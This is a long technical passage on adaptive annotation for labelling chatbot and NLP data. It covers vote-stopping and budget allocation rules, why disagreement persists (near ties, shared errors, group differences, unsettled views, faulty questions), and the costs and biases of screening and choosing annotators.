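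The mix of votes on an item is an obvious but poor measure of how uncertain its label is. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) presents this measure under the heading "What Not To Do". Suppose annotators are right 60% of the time. An item with 600 votes for "harmful" and 400 for "safe" is very mixed, but its label is practically certain. An item with three votes, all for "harmful", has nearly one chance in four of being labelled wrongly. A rule that gives more votes to the most mixed items keeps adding them to the first item and never returns to the second. In the paper's test, this rule did worse in the long run than round-robin, the fixed design that gives each item a vote in turn.

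Their alternative first treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the unknown share of "harmful" votes, then updates those probabilities as votes arrive. The uncertainty score is the probability that the share is on the other side of one half from the current majority. It is 6% for three votes to none, 31% for two to one and almost zero for 600 to 400. Across 12 datasets, this rule produced more accurate labels than round-robin. When each vote was right 60% of the time, it also raised the average accuracy of classifiers trained on the labels from 73.7% to 76.4%. Combining the score with a classifier's own uncertainty raised that accuracy to 79.5%.

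In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) attribute much of that last gain to finding mislabelled items. A classifier trained on noisy labels tends to make uncertain predictions for the items whose labels are wrong, so those predictions help identify labels worth checking. They also include the overall frequency of each label in the uncertainty score, which matters when harm is rare. If 3% of answers are harmful, their formula gives an answer with three "safe" votes a 99.8% probability of being safe, but gives an answer with three "harmful" votes only a 38% probability of being harmful. A rule that stopped collecting votes in both cases would leave many safe answers labelled harmful.

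All these experiments simulated noise by flipping labels at random, with the same probability for every item. Sheng and colleagues list the assumption of equal difficulty and the absence of real annotators among their limitations. Their results are therefore evidence for the gain from stopping early, but don't test the gain from adapting to uneven difficulty.

*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) studies how to choose each next vote under a fixed budget so that the most items end up with the right label. Calculating the best choice exactly is infeasible for a large log, so a good shortcut is needed. The standard one, called the knowledge gradient, picks the item whose next vote is expected to improve accuracy most. Suppose answer A has two "harmful" votes, B has one vote each way, and C has a single "harmful" vote. One more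 vote cannot reverse the label of A or C, so its expected gain is zero for both. For B it is 3/16, so the rule rightly chooses B. But once no item has a tied vote, every expected gain is zero. If the program chooses between equal gains by list order, it spends the rest of the budget on the first item, however large the budget.

Their remedy, the optimistic knowledge gradient, scores each item by the better of its two possible outcomes. A scores 1/16, B 3/16 and C 1/8, so B comes first, then C, then A. Chen and colleagues prove that accuracy under this rule tends to 100% as the budget grows, if annotators are interchangeable.

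The rule does not always give the hardest items the most votes. In a simulation with 21 items, whose shares of positive votes ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, a budget of five votes per item went mainly to moderately close items, such as those at 0.35 or 0.4, and less went to the items closest to an even split. At 15 votes per item, the items at 0.45 and 0.55 still received more than the one at 0.5. The item at 0.5 received the most only at 50 votes per item. As with a loose error target, a team with a small budget that wants as many correct labels as possible should leave the closest items to a guess.

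Annotators had judged 800 pairs of sentences on whether the second followed from the first. The optimistic rule reached 92.05% accuracy on these pairs using four of the ten available votes per pair. That version also estimated each annotator's reliability, so part of its success came from choosing annotators. Without those estimates, it did about as well as two rival rules, including the score by Ipeirotis and colleagues. A later rule, in *Bayes-Optimal Effort Allocation in Crowdsourcing* (2015), beat the optimistic rule in simulation and came within 0.03% of the best possible result on a large problem. More sophisticated selection rules therefore have little left to gain under these models, and a team would do better to check whether the model fits its annotators.

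The advice to concentrate votes can reverse when the goal is to predict the rest of a panel's votes from some of them. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this on three datasets. The first extra vote on an item improved the predictions two and a half to three times as much as the second. Spreading a fixed budget over many items beat concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budget settings tested.

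### A test with professional annotators

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a stopping rule on about a million answers from a professional annotation platform. The 94 annotators looked at objects cut out of street scenes filmed from cars and answered questions such as whether the object was a person or a statue. Each question had 5 to 12 answers, and only 4.2% of all answers differed from the majority or were "can't solve".

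The rule predicts whether the next planned answer will disagree with the final majority. It cancels the answer if disagreement is likely and the question already has at least three answers with little dissent among them. With hourly updates, it removed over 35% of the repeat answers and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. It preserved the labels better than cutting a similar number of answers unselectively. The platform was already assigning more answers to ambiguous images, so the rule achieved this reduction in a design that was already adaptive.

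The test replayed a stored log and counted a label as correct if it matched the majority of the original answers. It therefore shows that a cheaper procedure can reproduce the labels of a more expensive one, but not that those labels are true. The rule also saves money by cancelling the answers most likely to differ from the majority, so the remaining votes give a false label distribution.

The log also supports the assumption that items differ in difficulty. Knowing an image's ambiguity improved the ranking of answers by risk of dissent about twice as much as knowing the annotator's identity, although the annotator mattered slightly more on another measure of fit. Both effects were large, and a model that included both did best. The risk of dissent also changed with how long an annotator had worked without a break, but the models above assume that each person's accuracy is fixed.

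## Disagreement that more votes cannot settle

The stopping and selection rules described so far treat an unsettled item as one that needs more votes, but on some items more votes do not help produce a reliable label. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that people judging whether one sentence follows from another keep disagreeing as more ratings are collected, and that noise alone does not explain the disagreement. Extra votes can fail to settle an item for five reasons: near ties, errors that annotators share, groups with lasting differences of view, people without a settled view, and faulty questions.

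### Near ties

If a share p of the population would call an answer harmful, the majority of n votes comes out right with 95% probability when

n ≈ 2.7 · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

This gives about 65 votes for a 60/40 split, 270 for 55/45 and 6,800 for 51/49. At $5 a vote, one label at 51/49 costs $34,000, over two-thirds of the chatbot team's budget.

A rule that always picks the least certain item keeps returning to items on which judges are evenly split. After n votes on such an item, one answer typically leads by about √n votes, which is no more than chance would produce, so the label never becomes more certain. Sheng and colleagues score each item by the estimated probability that its current majority is wrong. For an evenly split item, this score averages about 25% whether the item has 100 votes or 10,000. The score for a clear item drops to almost zero after a few votes, so the rest of the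 votes go to the evenly split items.

Stopping once one label leads by a fixed number of votes limits how many votes are collected, but on a closely split item the resulting label is nearly arbitrary. With a required lead of eight, voting on a 51/49 item ends after about 64 votes on average, and the winner is the true majority label only 58% of the time. The final lead is eight votes, the same as on a unanimous item, so a team that stores only the labels can't tell the two items apart.

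Near ties may be common, though how common will vary between datasets. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) studied 2,700 multiple-choice items from Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform, each with at least 50 answers. The gap in vote share between the two most popular answers was spread roughly evenly from zero to one. On yes-or-no questions, an even spread would put 20% of items at 60/40 or closer, 10% at 55/45 or closer and 2% at 51/49 or closer. The street-scene annotations described earlier must contain far fewer close items, since only 4.2% of the answers were dissenting or "can't solve".

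With an even spread, the number of votes needed rises steeply as the team tries to settle items with closer splits. The averages below assume that the team knows each item's split in advance and collects no votes on items it cannot settle.

| Closest split the team settles | Share of items settled | Average votes per item |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 80% | 9 |
| 55/45 | 90% | 22 |
| 51/49 | 98% | 130 |

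If the spread continued all the way to an exact tie, the average would be infinite.

Some near ties have a true answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of judging from a photograph whether someone is an adult. The crowd splits on people within a year or two of 18, although a birth certificate would settle the matter. In such cases the team should collect better evidence instead of more votes.

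### Errors that annotators share

When annotators tend to make the same mistakes, each new vote partly repeats the earlier ones. Suppose that any two annotators' errors have correlation r. The average of n votes then has 1 + (n − 1)r times the variance it would have with independent errors, so n votes are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/r. With r = 0.2, five votes are worth 2.8, twenty are worth 4.2, and no number of votes is worth more than five.

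This can happen even when annotators don't influence one another, if some answers mislead most of them. Suppose 95% of the answers in a log are ordinary ones that each annotator misjudges 10% of the time, and the other 5% are misleading ones that each annotator misjudges 80% of the time. The annotators' errors then have a correlation of 0.2. If voting stops at a lead of three, ordinary answers take 3.7 votes on average and misleading ones take 4.8, so the misleading ones look only slightly harder. But the vote is wrong on 98.5% of the misleading answers, and the overall error rate is 5.05%. Requiring a lead of eight raises the average from 3.8 to 10.2 votes per answer and lowers the error rate only to 5.00%.

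Researchers have measured such correlations most directly in model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 sentence pairs to nine language models from seven developers, released in 2024 and 2025. Each pair already had 100 human labels, and a model counted as wrong if it differed from the human majority. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth only 2.2 independent votes, and a panel with that correlation could not exceed 2.6 however many models it had. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A rule that requested more votes only after a split would leave those 29 errors uncorrected. Better ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy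 and that of independent judges.

The problem is milder in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where ten model judges compared 1,133 pairs of responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so ten votes gave only as much information as 3.5 independent votes.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones and suggests that the problem is specific to models. The estimate is weak evidence for that, because Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each pair's 100 and scored them against the majority of the same 100, so an error that most people share counts as a correct answer. For example, the public's trust in inaccurate medical advice would not show up in this test.

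### Groups with lasting differences

Two groups of careful annotators may understand a question in the same way and still answer it differently. If a share w of the pool comes from a group in which a fraction a says "harmful", and the rest from a group in which a fraction b does, the pool's overall rate is

p = wa + (1 − w)b

More votes measure p, a and b more precisely, but they leave open whose answer should become the label.

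In the lynching-tree conversation, 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters chose "unsafe". At those rates, a pool of only these two groups has an "unsafe" majority only if less than 59% of it is White. Near that proportion the item is almost tied, so an adaptive rule collects many extra votes on it, even though the label depends on who is recruited. The rule may also unintentionally change the proportion of White raters, if the first three votes come from people working in the morning and the next twenty from whoever is online at night.

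Recruiting by demographic quota addresses only part of this disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate 150 chatbot prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in ratings. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. But these traits did not account for most of the disagreement between annotators.

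### People without a settled view

Two people can have a lasting disagreement only if each has a lasting view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no such view and answer because the task requires it. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the annotator had no preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. Because they selected the cases for their inconsistency, the counts don't show how common the problem is.

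The PluriHarms data include three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated one version of a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0. When many people answer this inconsistently, their votes look like a near tie, and adaptive querying collects more votes.

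Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but their appendix supports smaller figures. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt from the whole pool, from its more consistent half and from its less consistent half. Compared with the whole pool, the majority label changed on 17 prompts for the more consistent half and on 11 for the less consistent half. The paper doesn't state the total number of prompts in this comparison, but PluriHarms has 150, so removing the less consistent half changed 11.3% of the labels. The share reaches 18.7% only if the two counts are added. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' mean ratings, so removing one half would move the overall mean by roughly half as much.

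The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who distinguishes a request for prevention advice from a request for methods therefore counts as inconsistent, while someone who rates every self-harm prompt alike counts as consistent. The flipped labels may thus reflect two ways of judging harm rather than a difference between real preferences and noise. Either way, the choice of annotators changes about one label in nine.

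### Faulty questions

Some disagreements come from the answer form. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments and the conversations they appeared in, annotators reviewed their disagreements and marked those in which both answers were correct. They had originally chosen identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. More votes would only have measured how popular each correct answer was. A form that accepts several answers removes the conflict between them.

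The question "Which response is better?" has a similar fault, because it asks for one verdict on several qualities. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets that record which of two chatbot responses each annotator preferred. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

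They then read a sample of 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request is underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
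| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| The responses refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that style or underspecification influences over 75% of the disagreements, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators for their reasons or have them judge a pair twice, so they can't tell a lasting taste for short answers from a passing one. When three of the researchers classified the same new examples, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

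A team can remove much of this disagreement by asking separately which response is more accurate and which has the better length, and by telling annotators how to read an unclear request. If it keeps the single question, the disagreement becomes hard to detect in reward models, which learn from preference labels to score responses. Zhang and colleagues trained such models and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. The models separated the scores of the two responses almost as widely on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, and using a small difference in scores to identify strongly diverging pairs worked slightly worse than chance. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not help, because a model that gives each response a single number cannot represent a split. Models that predicted a spread of scores did better. The best of them ranked a diverging pair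 as more contested than an agreed one about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2.

Model judges' verdicts also obscured the disagreement. On MultiPref, a model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which people's preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. A design that consults people only when the model judge declares a tie would therefore miss most of the contested pairs.

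Whether an item is contested can also depend on how the team asks about it. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science graduate students label 720 chatbot conversations, each with two possible responses. Two students labelled each conversation. They rated each response separately from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better one and said by how much. Overall agreement was similar in both formats. But the lists of items on which the two students were at least three points apart had an overlap of only 0.25 between formats, on a scale where identical lists score 1. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of just 0.2 with its size in the other.

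Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are universally ambiguous. Their design probably exaggerates this, because with only two annotators per item, a large disagreement is a noisy sign of ambiguity. Ratings and preferences also measure different things. If a strict student rates two responses 2 and 1 and a lenient student rates them 5 and 4, they differ by three points on each response but prefer the same one. Still, the same students expressed the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time, which is a reason not to treat difficulty as a fixed property of the item.

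Pooling votes from the two formats did not resolve the disagreement on contested items. For items that had divided the students in the preference format, a standard measure of agreement rose from −0.69 to −0.11, still below the zero expected by chance. For the other items, it fell from 0.72 to 0.55. Votes on an old wording are therefore a poor supplement to votes on a new one, and a team that rewrites its question late may have to discard the votes it has already collected.

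Finding faults in the guidelines early is cheaper. The annotation process in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) begins with a pilot of about 50 items, which the team uses to find gaps in the guidelines before five people label each item. With five votes per item, a pilot of that size would require 250 judgments and cost the chatbot team $1,250. Some disagreement remained after the team revised the guidelines. The paper argues that unclear guidelines did not cause it, because all five annotators gave different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, since a guideline with two plausible readings would split the annotators between two labels, not five.

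### Caps, unresolved labels and a diagnostic sample

The simplest protection is a cap on votes per item. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) includes one in its stopping problem. If splits are spread evenly, as Abraham and colleagues found, and each item gets the votes it needs up to a cap of 65, the average is about 22 votes per item. A fifth of the items reach the cap, and they account for 13 of those 22 votes. The budget of 10,000 judgments would then cover about 460 answers. Raising the cap to 270 would settle another tenth of the items but reduce coverage to about 200 answers. A cap does not help with errors that judges share, because voting on those items stops early.

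When judges are split 55/45, the leading answer after 65 votes is the true majority 79% of the time. At 51/49, that falls to 56%. Recording such items as "unresolved" is more honest than recording the leader, but the team then needs a policy for them, such as deleting any answer whose harm is in dispute. Dropping them from a test set removes some of its most important cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks scored by model judges, but in 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts they identified in one benchmark, the disagreement was about whether the chatbot should comply or refuse.

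An unresolved item also isn't necessarily evenly split. With 33 "harmful" votes out of 65, the true share could be from about 39% to 63%, and the team would need nearly 400 votes to estimate it to within five points. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest letting annotators answer "unsure", which takes almost no extra effort and helps distinguish people who have no view from those who disagree with each other.

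A team can collect many votes on a small sample to learn which structures its log contains. The sample should be random. Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels per item for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), but for two of their three sources they used only items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. This works well for studying contested items, but it can't reveal errors on items where all five original annotators agreed.

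The chatbot team might ask the same 25 people to judge 40 random answers, for 1,000 judgments or a tenth of its budget. It could then check for each structure:

- Many items with votes close to an even split, and no pattern in who votes together, suggest near ties. Their frequency helps the team to set the cap.
- People who side with one another on item after item suggest groups with lasting differences. This check works only if the same people judge every item.
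- An expert's review of all 40 majority labels, including the unanimous ones, can expose shared errors.
- Changed votes after a rewording suggest a faulty question or unsettled views. Asking some annotators to explain their answers helps to tell which.

A sample this small finds only common problems. If 5% of the log misleads everybody, there is a 13% chance that none of the 40 answers comes from that part. With 25 votes per item, the margin of error on each item's vote share is about 20 percentage points, so we can distinguish a 90/10 split from an even one, but not a 60/40 split.

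Finding people without settled views requires repeating questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with 20 or more other items in between. At 15 repeats each, 25 people would make 375 extra judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that such checks cost an extra 5–10% of an annotation budget. This rises to 15–25% with reworded versions of some items, and to over 50% for a full study with delayed retests, several populations and interviews.

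## Choosing which annotator to ask

The rules described so far set how many votes each item gets but not who casts them. If some annotators are far more accurate than others, a team can save votes by asking the accurate ones, but it first has to find out who they are. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the team can ask the same people again, and on whether annotators differ in skill or in outlook.

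### When annotators cannot be called back

On many crowdsourcing platforms, whoever is online picks up the next batch of work and may never return. Karger, Oh and Shah analysed this situation for equally hard items in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2013). Annotator j answers each yes-or-no item correctly with probability pⱼ, which the team can judge only by comparing that person's answers with other people's. Crowd quality, σ², is the average of (2pⱼ − 1)², as in Khetan and Oh's later model.

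A random assignment fixed in advance provably needs at most (32/σ²) · log(2/ε) votes per item to bring the error rate down to ε. For the least favourable crowd with a given σ², every adaptive scheme needs at least a constant times (1/σ²) · log(1/2ε) votes per item. In that worst case, adapting can therefore save at most a constant factor, however poor the crowd or strict the error target. The team can choose which items the next person sees but not who that person is, and because the items are equally hard, it has little reason to prefer one to another.

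A constant-factor saving can still be useful. In an earlier example, stopping once one answer led by enough votes roughly halved the number of votes needed, which is consistent with the theorem. The constants in the proofs are also loose. For fixed designs, the number of votes proved sufficient is at least 64 times the number proved necessary.

A fixed design can also use differences in reliability after the votes are collected. In the worst case, the number of votes needed grows as 1/σ⁴ with simple majority voting, but only as 1/σ² if people are weighted by their estimated reliability. The weighting works only if each person answers enough items. With ℓ votes per item and r items per person, (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)σ⁴ must exceed 1. If σ² is 0.1 and each item gets five votes, each person must answer more than 26 items. In a test on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 28 people compared colours in 50 items,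 and σ² was about 0.175. Weighting started to beat majority voting at around eight votes per item, while the theory predicted five.

For some crowds, however, a simple adaptive scheme does much better. Suppose three annotators in ten are always right and the rest guess. The team divides 900 answers into 30 batches of 30. It gives the first batch to one new person after another until two people agree on all 30, then accepts their judgments and moves on to the next batch. Two guessers agree on a whole batch about once in a billion times, while two perfect annotators always agree. Finding two perfect annotators takes 6.7 people on average, so the scheme uses about 6,000 judgments and makes almost no errors.

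A fixed design with seven votes per answer would use 6,300 judgments, but about 8% of the answers would by chance go only to guessers (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). Half of those labels would be wrong even if the team knew who was guessing. The adaptive scheme avoids this because one batch is enough to recognise a perfect annotator, and the team keeps looking until it has found two. The scheme fails without perfect annotators, because two people who are each 90% accurate agree on a whole batch of 30 only about once in 400 times, and the team would run out of money before finding such a pair.

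### What screening costs

If annotators can be called back, a team can test them on questions with known answers and keep the best. To tell an annotator with accuracy a from one with accuracy b, with a 5% chance of error each way, the number of test questions needed is about

n ≈ 2.7 · (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²

A test of about 40 questions, with a pass mark of 33, can tell an annotator who is 90% accurate from one who is 70% accurate. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 750 questions. At $5 an answer, the tests cost $200 and $3,750 per candidate. An annotator who labels 80% of 40 test items correctly could have a true accuracy of about 65% to 90%, though *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes anyone with that score as 80% accurate.

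Suppose half the candidates are 90% accurate and half are 70% accurate. About half of them pass the 40-question test, so the team pays for about 80 test answers per accepted annotator. Three votes from accepted annotators give the right label 96.6% of the time, allowing for the few weaker candidates who also pass. An unscreened pool needs seven votes to do as well. Each accepted annotator must therefore judge about 60 items before the savings cover the cost of the test.

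| Items judged by each accepted annotator | Answers labelled with 10,000 judgments, tests included |
|---|---|
| No screening | 1,430 |
| 30 | 920 |
| 200 | 2,400 |

Screening breaks even somewhat later if the alternative is to weight the unscreened votes by reliability, which needs no test questions. It breaks even earlier if the team ends each test once the result is clear, which roughly halves the average number of questions.

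If the candidates are 80% and 75% accurate instead, a vote from someone who passed replaces only about 1.2 unscreened votes. The team pays for about 1,500 test answers per accepted annotator and recovers the cost only after that person has judged about 7,000 items. Screening therefore saves money when annotators stay a long time and differ widely in skill.

The differences between annotators must also last. Liao and colleagues found that the risk of dissent changed with how long an annotator had worked without a break, and *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* proposes a recommender system that accounts for mood and fatigue. Karger and colleagues note that people may stop trying once they have qualified, and that someone with a bad record can open a new account.

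Karger and colleagues note that customers typically don't pay for qualifying questions, so screening is cheap for the team only because candidates answer them unpaid. Test questions hidden among the ordinary work help less. They can improve the constant but not the 1/σ² rule, because the theoretical limit on fixed designs applies even to a team that knows every annotator's reliability.

When crowds charge different prices, Karger and colleagues show that a team should hire only from the crowd with the highest σ² per dollar. An annotator who is 90% accurate has (2p − 1)² = 0.64, and one who is 70% accurate has 0.16, so by this measure the more accurate annotator is worth up to four times the pay.

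### Choosing the item and the annotator together

A test score treats skill as a single number, although a lawyer may be a good judge of legal answers and a poor judge of music recommendations. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore choose the item and the annotator together. Their items are pairs of chatbot responses to the same request, and the aim is to train a reward model. If the better response has a true score Δ higher than the other, an annotator prefers it with probability

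μ = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

The number β is the annotator's "rationality". It is zero for someone who guesses and very large for someone who always picks the better response. Each annotator has a separate β for each topic.

The reward model computes a response's score from a list of its features, using weights that the team wants to estimate. Let z be the difference between the two responses' features. The Fisher information of an answer, a measure of how much it is expected to sharpen the estimate, is the matrix β²μ(1 − μ)zzᵀ. Let H be the sum of these matrices over all answers so far. A D-optimal design makes the determinant of H as large as possible, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. The next query that raises the determinant most is the combination of item and annotator with the highest value of

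β²μ(1 − μ) · zᵀH⁻¹z

The first factor depends on how the annotator would handle the pair of responses. The second is large when the team knows little about the features on which the two responses differ. The program uses its current estimate of the weights to calculate the product of the two factors for every combination of annotator and pair. It then asks the annotator in the combination with the largest product to judge that pair, updates the estimate and repeats.

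*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) found in experiments that the most rational annotator isn't always the best choice, and Liu and colleagues later proved it. For a given Δ, the first factor is highest when the annotator would pick the better response about 92% of the time. An annotator who always picks it shows which response is better but not by how much, while a less consistent annotator's error rate also indicates the size of the gap. A team that only needs the correct label has no reason to prefer the less accurate annotator.

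The advantage of noisy annotators can be purely theoretical. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant. The three kinds of paper score 8, 5 and 1 for relevance, and the professors' rationalities are 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues point out that the second professor is sometimes more informative than the third. But it would take about 40,000 of the second professor's answers to estimate the gap between two scores with a standard error of one point.

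Freedman and colleagues' program also decides when to ask, since each question takes the place of a recommendation. In 20 simulated problems, it earned more when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. This is unsurprising, because two-thirds of random picks yield a professor who is guessing or nearly guessing. Real annotators who have passed even a basic test will differ much less in accuracy.

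Liu and colleagues used simulations to compare the gain from choosing items with the gain from choosing annotators. They drew 1,000 labels from 10,000 candidate items and 20 annotators, whose rationalities were spread evenly between 0 and 2. The average error in the estimated weights was 3.30 with random selection, 2.16 when the program chose only the annotators, 1.48 when it chose only the items and 1.25 when it chose both. Choosing annotators added fairly little once the items were well chosen. The method also did better when rationalities ranged up to 3 than when they ranged up to 1, but this doesn't show that variety itself helps, because the wider range also has a higher average.

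The gains on real preference data were small. Liu and colleagues sorted the annotators in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They trained reward models on 5,000 labels and had each model pick the best of two to four responses, which people had already scored out of 100. The chosen responses averaged 69.7 with joint selection, 69.3 when the program chose only the annotators and 68.7 with random selection. When the program selected 100 queries at a time instead of 50, the lead over random selection was only 0.5 points. Liu and colleagues had estimated each group's rationality from existing preference data before selection, so a new project would have to buy such data first.

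### When annotators differ in outlook

These methods all assume that annotators are trying to report the same thing, whether a true label or a shared set of preferences, and differ only in how well they do it. If annotators differ in outlook, there is no best annotator, and a rule that favors agreement excludes those with minority views.

Suppose everyone makes careless errors on 5% of items, and 30% of the pool belong to a group whose considered answers differ from the majority's on a quarter of items. Members of the larger group will agree with the majority label 95% of the time, and equally careful members of the smaller group 72.5% of the time. If the team uses majority labels as the answer key for its 40-question test, about nine in ten of the smaller group will fail and almost everyone else will pass. The smaller group's share of the pool will fall from 30% to about 4%. The remaining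 annotators will agree more, and the data will look better.

Freedman and colleagues warn of this effect in their own method. If estimates of rationality are biased, the program may rarely ask some groups, so they suggest auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly the program distributes its questions. An audit alone cannot determine how much weight each group should have. In a later review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Liu, Shi and Sun argue that the team must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, each group's preferences, each person's, or a compromise that is robust to their differences.

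One possible aim is to represent minority and majority views equally, though few researchers have designed selection rules for this. Gruber and colleagues make the choice of annotator a separate step in active learning, but they cite only two studies that propose ways to choose among human annotators. One of these, *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024), reports an early test that draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a fair society does as well as possible by its worst-off members. In this test, the worst-off are the annotators whose views the model predicts worst.

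At each step, their program picks a batch of items, either at random or where the model is least certain, and obtains one person's label for each. They compared four ways of choosing that person:

- Random choice.
- Label minority, which picks the person who has most often given the label that is rarest in the data so far.
- Semantic diversity, which picks the person whose previous items are least like the new one.
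- Representation diversity, which picks the person whose record of items and labels is least like those of the other available annotators.

They simulated the process on three sets of stored labels: 990 chatbot conversations with about 73 safety ratings each, 35,000 tweets with about four labels each, and 50,000 social media comments with about three each. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual label distributions, where zero means identical. They also measured this distance for individual annotators' labels, averaged over the 10% of annotators whom the model predicted worst. The table gives the results for the chatbot conversations when items were chosen at random. The savings are relative to training on every label.

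| Who labels each chosen item | Labels saved | Distance, all annotators together | Distance, worst-predicted 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, random | 37% | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| One person, label minority | 33% | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| One person, semantic diversity | 36% | 0.103 | 0.447 |
| One person, representation diversity | 30% | 0.142 | 0.370 |
| Everyone available | 0.1% | 0.112 | 0.425 |

Choosing annotators at random saved as many labels as any other rule, so the saving came from asking one person at a time instead of all 73, not from how that person was chosen. The choice did affect whose views the model learned: representation diversity brought its predictions closer to the worst-predicted annotators but further from the annotators as a whole. The savings are somewhat idealised, because van der Meer and colleagues counted labels only up to the best version of the model, which they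 identified after running the whole process.

The rules need a large pool of annotators. With only three or four people per tweet or comment, the program had few to choose from, and choosing annotators saved little or nothing compared with collecting all the labels for each selected item. In a large pool, a rule that seeks out dissent can overstate it. Van der Meer and colleagues sorted the chatbot conversations into low, medium and high disagreement. Late in the process, 64% of conversations fell in the right category when annotators were chosen at random, but only 17% did when they were chosen by representation diversity, mostly because the labels showed too much disagreement. The researchers concede that seeking an even mix of labels can give too much influence to very small minorities or to noise.

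A team that wants each group's average opinion can instead ask more people from the groups where it expects a language model's errors to be large. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) adapted Zrnic and Candès's method to do this for three age groups' ratings of how polite or offensive a text was. The model they used was least accurate for people aged 50 and over.

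| | Ratings from people aged 50+ | Error for people aged 50+ | Average error, all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, uniform sampling | 9.2 | 13.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Politeness, adaptive sampling | 12.2 | 11.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Offensiveness, uniform sampling | 21.6 | 5.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Offensiveness, adaptive sampling | 25.8 | 5.2 points | 6.0 points |

The older group's error on offensiveness fell by 0.4 points, but these averages imply that the error for the two younger groups rose from about 3.0 to 6.4 points. Shifting about four ratings to the older group seems too small a change to explain such a rise, so unstable weights or chance variation over the 20 trials may have contributed. A fixed quota for each age group would also guarantee older people more ratings, without forecasting the model's errors, but Mehrotra and colleagues didn't include one in their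 baselines.

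## Adaptive tests: matching question difficulty to ability

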